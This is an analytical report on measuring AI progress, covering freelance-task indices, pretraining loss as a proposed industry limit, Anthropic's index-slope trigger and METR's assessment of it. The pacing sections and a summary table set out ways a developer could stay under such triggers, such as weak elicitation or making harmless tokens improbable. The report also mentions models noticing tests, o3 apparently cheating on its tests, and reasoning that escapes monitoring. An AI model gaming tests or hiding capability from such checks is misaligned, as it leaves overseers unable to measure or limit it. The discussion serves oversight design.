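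If a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to 14%. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

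### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance jobs that a paid professional has already completed. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, the index's 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, from architecture to audio production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

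When the RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The next table compares the three newest results with the same models' scores on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 15.8% |
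| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 6.3% |

The index correctly ranks these models by how many projects they complete, though three models is a very small sample. It gives little idea of how much they differ. Fable 5 is five index points ahead of GPT-5.5 but completes two and a half times as many projects. Budget may explain some of that difference, since Fable 5 had $150 per project and the others had $50. The testers gave Fable 5 more because it costs more per token.

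新智元 gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which matches 35 successes in the 218 projects completed before US export controls interrupted the evaluation. The Center's 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the testers probably finished the remaining projects later.

The sixfold rise in less than a year came partly from better models and partly from changes the Center for AI Safety made to the set-up. Agents can now operate more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop and have up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticises each piece of work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. Customers can use similar tools, so the rise is real for them even if it overstates how much the models improved. The low percentages may also make progress look smaller than it is. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses for the ECI, going from 2.5% to 15.8% takes the same increase in capability as going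 from 50% to 88%.

Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center tried an AI judge. It tuned the judge until the judge's overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%, then applied it to newer models. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge accepted 17.9%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 8.3% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

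In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI judge could miss this because it would have to open the model in the right program and look at it, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. Automatic grading would have put GPT-5.5's automation rate on the RLI at almost three times the rate the human evaluators found.

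The RLI results also conflict with the idea behind time horizons, because success doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models can take minutes to finish some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report time horizons for this work, although it accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within fields such as coding.

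### Epoch's own jobs

*The Epoch Brief* reported in October 2026 that Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The work of the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the items on the checklists Epoch would use to judge an employee. Hong and colleagues count only 100% as good enough to automate a task, because otherwise someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In November, Hong reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had also fallen short of the employee standard.

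A model that scores 65% on a checklist may still rarely finish a whole job. If a job has ten items and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. With a 93% chance per item, it would meet all ten about half the time, and with 98%, about four times in five. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest how scores could rise for years with little effect on how much work people hand over to AI, and how that amount could then increase quickly.

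Epoch's average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which the researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, they will keep finding failures even as models improve.

The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. For example, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart, while Epoch's human designer made a clean, simple one.

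Companies' own data seem to show the same pattern. Naam compared extrapolated task lengths with OpenAI's internal figures. The gap between them widened from June to October 2026 because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than predicted.

### Tasks without an answer key

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tests of judgement to METR's evaluations. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The press summary's headline is about AI lagging on judgement, while METR's own title is about rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research.

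A result of zero is hard to interpret. If the researchers had scored only ten designs, a model that produces a useful one a quarter of the time would still have had a 6% chance of producing none. A pass-or-fail test also gives the same zero to a model that is nearly good enough and one that is far from it, so it can't show progress until the first success.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the experiment with better models. But they object to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most evaluations of that ability use tasks with easily verified answers.

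The usual explanation for the gap is reinforcement learning, which requires many graded attempts. A program can grade a piece of code in seconds at almost no cost. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. Benchmark makers also need grading that is quick, cheap and hard to dispute, so they choose much the same tasks as those used in reinforcement learning. An index built from such benchmarks will overstate a model's ability at other work, even if no developer tries to game it.

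This explanation fits mathematics and coding well, but not every failure. Anyone with a good ear can check a music transcription against the recording, yet models still can't transcribe music. On freelance projects, models sometimes fail because they use the software poorly, which has little to do with judgement and can probably be fixed with training.

The claim that the gap is growing also needs more support, because researchers would have to measure both kinds of task repeatedly to show it. Scores on the RLI, which people judge and which includes a lot of design work, have risen quickly, so AI progress on such work seems more likely to be lagging than to have reached a limit.

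How much this matters depends on how much of a job is open-ended. Newsroom America summarises the finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

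Even if the doubling is real, AI could still have poor research judgement. Suppose AI does 60% of the work six times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The whole project then takes half as long. If AI did that 60% instantly, the project would still go only two and a half times as fast, because people would do the other 40% at their old speed. Forecasts of a much larger acceleration therefore depend on the abilities that METR's new tests found weak.

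### Open problems

High scores have carried over well to some of the hardest real work, where people can check the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing within three days. No developer could have trained a model on the solutions to these open problems, because nobody had them.

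Results like these make it implausible that models have merely learned to pass tests. A high FrontierMath score went together with the ability to do new mathematics, which is about as much as anyone could ask of a mathematics benchmark. But the successes resemble benchmark tasks in that mathematicians or a computer can check a proof line by line, and people had already picked out the problems as worth solving. Reports of this kind seldom include the number of other problems a model tried and failed to solve, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

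Some evidence from open-ended work is also favourable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for a blog post and got a video with a twist ending. He saw creativity and judgement in it and calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This is one person's reaction to one video, but it still counts against the view that models are good only at tasks with an answer key. Mollick's definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

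Progress at the top of an index can also be hard to notice in daily use. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 will be no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for long or very difficult tasks. A record score may therefore matter much more to a physicist than to someone who wants help with emails.

### When tests understate ability

Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are, for instance when the answer key contains errors, as MMLU's does. Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and correct answers to those questions score no marks. The faulty key then accounts for about 15% of the marks lost by a model that gets 30% of the other questions wrong, but about 72% of those lost by a model that gets only 2% wrong.

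Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor consider a tester who falls 10% short of the best set-up in each of nine respects, such as the tools or the reasoning setting. If the losses multiply, the model shows only 39% of what it can do. They warn that this is a simplification, because a good choice in one respect can make up for a poor one in another.

Academic papers also often test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 publication records from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the tested model with the best one available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The time between experiment and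 publication adds to that lag.

Nine months may be too high, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they examined state when the tests took place. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an ECI score for the model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. But researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to choose a current model, in which case the true gap is between three and nine months.

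The lag would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Readers can easily make a similar mistake with METR's developer trial by citing its 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data suggest a speedup.

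However, a finding based on an old model can still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they stress that a current model might fail them too.

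## What happens when a score becomes a limit or a trigger

A company that advertises a score wants it to be high. If the same score decides whether the company may train or release its next model, it has a reason to keep the score low.

Several of the tricks for raising scores also work in reverse, and weak elicitation is the simplest. Epoch's capability estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 4.4 points lower without extended reasoning, which equals three to four months of progress at the recent pace. A company could also choose tests that its model does badly on, or put its effort into abilities that the tests don't cover. It could do all of this without making a false statement. A tester who stops at the first reasonable set-up, instead of spending another month looking for a better one, will report a lower score and may well believe it is accurate.

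Customers limit how far a company can understate a model's capabilities, because they want to see the model at its best. A regulator could therefore require the safety test to use the same settings as the tests reported in the launch announcement. That check would not work for models that a company uses only internally, or for quantities that customers never see, such as pretraining loss.

### Loss and perplexity

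During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text. Loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging over all *N* tokens in a text gives

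*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position *i*. Researchers call *L* the loss, the cross-entropy or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^*L*.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible for ordinary text.

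### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to compress or predict a very large body of data. Loss directly measures how well that process succeeds. It also doesn't require anyone to have thought of the right test, which matters if new abilities arrive before benchmarks for them exist.

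In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. (At a loss of 0.69, a model's typical probability for the correct token is 50%.) He also expects the main methods of checking models' alignment to get worse, and models to notice more often when they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning.

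*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. A loss value is not tied to evaluations that a developer could use to decide what to do. It also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

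The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large an improvement is. A fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but only a seventh if it is 0.2. Equal steps in loss, like equal steps in index points, therefore need not be equal steps in anything else.

### The sevenfold change in slope

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

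In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report a two-part line fitted to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed eleven months to cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the old pace, but needs about seven weeks at the new one. Developers would therefore have very little time to agree on what to do once a model entered the window.

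The break may simply reflect OpenAI catching up after a slow period. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the break coincides with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The slow years would then be an unusually poor baseline. On METR's line, loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over the whole period is 0.047 a year, and the recent pace is a little over three times that. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall in loss should slow in 2027.

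Cotra and colleagues also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the break. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute, the number of calculations used in training, which would help show whether OpenAI's improvement came from larger training runs or better methods. Mowshowitz notes that the set of test code is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact but accepts that it could be.

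Another worry is that a test on code overstates recent models' ability because they train on more code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) measured open-weight models' loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly. This makes the worry less convincing, at least for open-weight models.

The ECI shows no comparable break. One possible reason is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR proposes this as a hypothesis in a note described by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary. If it is right, two models with the same loss could gain very different amounts from reasoning at length.

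### Why two laboratories' losses don't compare

Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token lower.

Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 117 for both. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second splits it into 180, their losses are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model would already be past Pachocki's window, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

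Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Responding to the criticism, OpenAI employees said this adjustment wasn't hard. The results also depend on the test text, and OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, which may be more repetitive at one company. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Until someone does, outsiders can compare how sharply each company's curve bends but not how low it is.

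### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

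| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 index points but hardly at all in loss. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If that also holds for Anthropic's version, a 22-point gain corresponds to more than four doublings. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

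The AECI may exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Like the public ECI, it may lean towards mathematics and coding, which reinforcement learning improves most, and GPT-4.5 may have been closer to o3 at other work. But only an extreme bias would explain 22 points. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, because a model that predicts text well is already capable and later training can add a lot.

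Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) mentions that they could do this by changing their training setup or the format of the evaluation. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur.

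Another version would be harder to spot. Suppose a company trains a model to assign a probability of one in a million to a harmless kind of token, such as one style of line break, that makes up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens then adds 13.8 to the total loss instead of about 0.7, which raises the average by 0.13. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would have a measured loss of 0.83. At the recent pace, that difference would hide about ten months of progress, and a little further training could probably reverse it.

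Kaplan's remaining objection is that, even if companies measured loss honestly, a cap would limit pretraining and lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller pretrained models. He thinks this could be less safe. METR's suspicion that reinforcement learning taught o3 to cheat on its tests supports his view.

However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A cap on loss might therefore produce models that cheat more but write out more of their reasoning, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

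### Would a limit on loss still help?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it would. They consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They call it good but worse than other ways of slowing down. They also concede most of the criticisms when defending it.

Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game a limit on loss, but consider it harder to game than a promise to write an acceptable safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number. Auditors could read the pretraining code and data, and could give a suspicious model extra training to bring out hidden ability. Borderline cases would remain, for example if a company stopped training its models to predict one token at a time. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rule. Pachocki's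 proposal doesn't specify who would judge borderline cases.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress. During a cap, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their company couldn't yet use at full scale. If the cap ended, or a company broke it, capabilities could catch up very quickly, and a rival might steal the methods in the meantime. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They still think a temporary delay would help, unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

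They also accept that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the cap. They think this makes a loss limit incomplete rather than harmful.

Ivanov's study gives some idea of how much progress a cap would leave out. Ivanov used loss and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued with no improvement in loss.

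Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, but stresses that it may not. With pretraining capped, companies would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning, so progress there could be faster than in Ivanov's data. That progress could also stop sooner if it depends on continued improvements in pretrained models.

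### An index slope as a trigger

Anthropic already uses a composite index, the AECI, to judge whether AI is speeding up its research. The index covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method. Anthropic fits two straight lines to its models' scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The threshold in its safety policy is a factor of two.

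Such a ratio is better than asking staff. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended adding indicators that would give earlier warning.

The slope raises new questions about which models to count. The line through Anthropic's earlier record-holders rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the line and had no effect on the ratio because it didn't set a record. Counting only record-holders makes sense for tracking Anthropic's best model, but it gives a single large model a lot of influence.

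By August the result was very close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

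No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the two numbers fall on opposite sides of the line. Even an honest company can prefer the lower side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

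### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR's own assessment followed in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

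A ratio of two slopes is very sensitive to the scores near the bend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year for 19 months and then by 29 points in the next year, a ratio of 1.9. If a retest raises the score at the bend by 2 points, the earlier slope becomes steeper, the later one becomes flatter, and the ratio falls to 1.7. If the retest lowers the score by 2 points, the ratio rises to 2.3. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold of two could therefore lower the ratio, without faking any results, by working to get a better score from the older model at the bend.

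*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that two internal models on METR's chart share dates with public ones but differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, probably because they are different versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also redrew the chart with a one-time jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this fit the data quite well. METR's assessment argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out.

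When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Even a well-measured speed-up wouldn't show that AI had caused it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The steeper slope began then, so anyone relying on the index alone would have credited AI too early.

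The 80% figure also depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The stated reason is plausible, since competitors would value details of how a company doubled its pace. But the same details would show whether the company had crossed its threshold, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

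### Loss, an index or training compute

Training compute is the other obvious basis for a limit. It is easier to estimate in advance than a test score, but it doesn't reflect improvements in method. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who disclosed this, said people tend to overestimate the figure. A limit at 10²⁶ would not have applied to most of those models.

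In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's total computing power that goes into improving capabilities. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses much more for serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. Unlike a cap on loss, a cap on this share would also slow the search for better methods, so less unused progress would build up.

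Under such a rule, companies would have a reason to describe capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that still works when companies do this. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Counting everything a company does would be the safest definition, but it would restrict safety research too.

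| Basis for a limit | What it misses | How a company could stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning, tools, longer reasoning | Make a few tokens very unlikely, change how the model splits text, move effort to later training |
| Composite index | Abilities that the tests leave out | Use weak elicitation, choose unfavourable tests |
| Slope of an index | Fast progress that was already fast in the baseline period | Get better results from older models, choose which versions count |
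| Compute used to train one model | Better methods | Train on a stronger model's answers, let the model reason for longer |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | More productive use of the permitted share | Describe research as product or safety work |

A gain that one measure misses often appears in another. The reinforcement learning behind o3 left loss almost unchanged but raised the AECI by 22 points. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less on this than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki's limits would use "other measurements" as well as perplexity. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research, with auditors inside the laboratories to verify the numbers.

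A rule that applies as soon as any one measure crosses its threshold is harder to evade but causes more false alarms. If three measures each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, a company has a 27% chance of at least one. Requiring all three to cross would cut that to 0.1%, but a company could then avoid the rule by keeping just one of them low.

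## Other ways to measure AI progress

Replacing one flawed number with another helps only if the new one fails less often or its failures are easier to notice. To compare the alternatives, it helps to ask what each one measures, how someone could raise the number without raising the ability, what it costs, and how long it stays useful.

### Tests that are harder to prepare for

| Type of test | What it measures | Raising the score without the ability | Cost | Useful life |
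|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Skill at problems the developer hasn't seen | Train on similar problems, or keep the questions when a tester sends them to the model | Experts must write and guard the questions | Until they leak or models solve nearly all of them |
| Questions written after a model's release | The same, with memorised answers ruled out | Practise the format of earlier rounds | New questions every round, free if a contest supplies them | Until the next models train on them |
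| Generated questions | A skill that a program can pose in endless variations | Learn the program's patterns | One program, then almost nothing | Until models master the patterns |
| Adaptive tests | A model's place on a scale of difficulty | Learn the questions that come up most often | A large bank of questions of known difficulty | Until the bank leaks or its hardest questions become easy |

A generated test might change the names and numbers in a word problem every time. A model that has memorised the original answer will fail, but one that has learned the template will pass without knowing much other mathematics. Generated questions are therefore better for detecting whether a model has trained on leaked questions than whether it has had practice on similar ones.

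An adaptive test gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) includes it among the methods that AI testers could adopt from educational testing. It needs fewer questions because it skips those that reveal little. With the logistic curve, the information in an answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. That is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.0475 for one it gets right 95% of the time, so 50 questions of the first kind give as much information as about 260 of the second. At $26.54 per task, which is what Claude Fable 5.2 cost on the Artificial Analysis index, asking the 50 instead of the 260 would save more than $5,000 per model.

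The drawback is that strong models all get much the same questions, so the most informative ones are exposed most often. The tester also needs to know how hard each question is, which is difficult to estimate if no model can answer it yet.

### A sealed test, step by step

An independent organisation that wanted to test programming ability could proceed like this:

1. Experts write 600 tasks, and other experts solve them to check that the grader accepts correct solutions.
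2. The organisation divides the tasks at random into three batches of 200. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each batch, which doesn't reveal the tasks but lets anyone check later that nobody swapped them.
3. When a new model comes out, the organisation runs it on the first batch together with three older models, all with the same tools and budget.
4. It publishes the results and then the tasks, so that critics can look for faulty ones.
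5. The next new model gets the second batch, along with the same three older models.

Testing the older models in both rounds helps compare results across them. If these models average 60% on the first batch and 55% on the second, the second batch is probably harder, and a new model's 70% on it indicates more ability than 70% on the first would.

Fresh questions make the scores less precise. A score of 70% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 6 points, so two models tested on different batches would have to differ by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same batch usually narrows the margin, but then the later model's developer has had time to see the tasks.

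To test a closed model, the organisation running the test has to send its questions to the developer's computers, and it then has only the developer's promise not to save them. Running the test on a third party's computers would solve that problem, but the developer would have to trust the third party with its model. If developers fund the organisation, they also have some influence over it, even if they never see a question in advance.

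### Changing the tests without breaking the trend

Statisticians who compile a consumer price index have to replace products that shops stop selling. They record the prices of the old and new products in the same period and join the two series there, so that the switch doesn't look like a price change. An AI index could do the same by running the same models on its old and new versions.

Three leading models each lost about 5 points between versions 4.0 and 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, so adding 5 points to the new scores makes the two versions fairly comparable. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Fable 5 lost 10 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 12. Rounding could explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell. Planning to score a dozen models on both versions would probably show whether one conversion fits them all.

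The overlap has to start early. Once all the leading models score about 95% on the old test, their scores are too close together to show how its scale relates to the new test's. Each join also adds some error, and nine independent errors of about a point each would misalign the first and last versions by about 3 points. No conversion can help if the new tests measure a different ability, which is Gregory Lewis's objection to the ECI's bend.

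An overlap requires extra test runs, and some older models may no longer be available. A publisher could still favour one developer through its choice of new tests. Announcing replacements months in advance would make that harder, although it would also give developers time to prepare for them.

### Reports with more than one number

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for six fields. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in real tasks in that field. Avoiding made-up answers makes up 15% of the legal index and 5% of the general one. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ by 55 percentage points on that measure. If the gap is the same on the version used for the legal index, it contributes about 8 points to the difference between their legal scores, compared with 2.75 points on the general index.

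Separate indices give only limited protection against inflated scores, because all six include AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. A developer that trained a model specifically for either test would raise that model's scores in every field.

An ability profile also accounts for what each question demands. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, rate questions on scales for a range of abilities and kinds of knowledge, then estimate the level of each demand at which a model starts to fail. This can help predict performance on a new task, which an overall average can't do if the task needs an unusual mix of abilities. But the ratings add another source of error, especially if an AI model assigns them, and leaked answers in the underlying tests can still distort the profile. The scales should stay useful longer than any set of questions because testers can add harder levels.

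Publishing results for each question takes almost no extra work and helps readers judge whether an improvement is due to chance. For example, a new model might answer 720 of 1,000 questions correctly when the old one answered 700. If the new model got 30 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 10 that the old one got right, chance is an unlikely explanation. If those numbers were 210 and 190, the improvement could easily be luck. Publishers can release these results by question number without revealing the questions. Truong and Koyejo work with a public dataset that covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions, so the amount of data is manageable.

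Reporting uncertainty ranges takes just as little effort. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on the ECI, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. At 14 points a year, that range spans almost six months of progress, so the two decimal places add little information.
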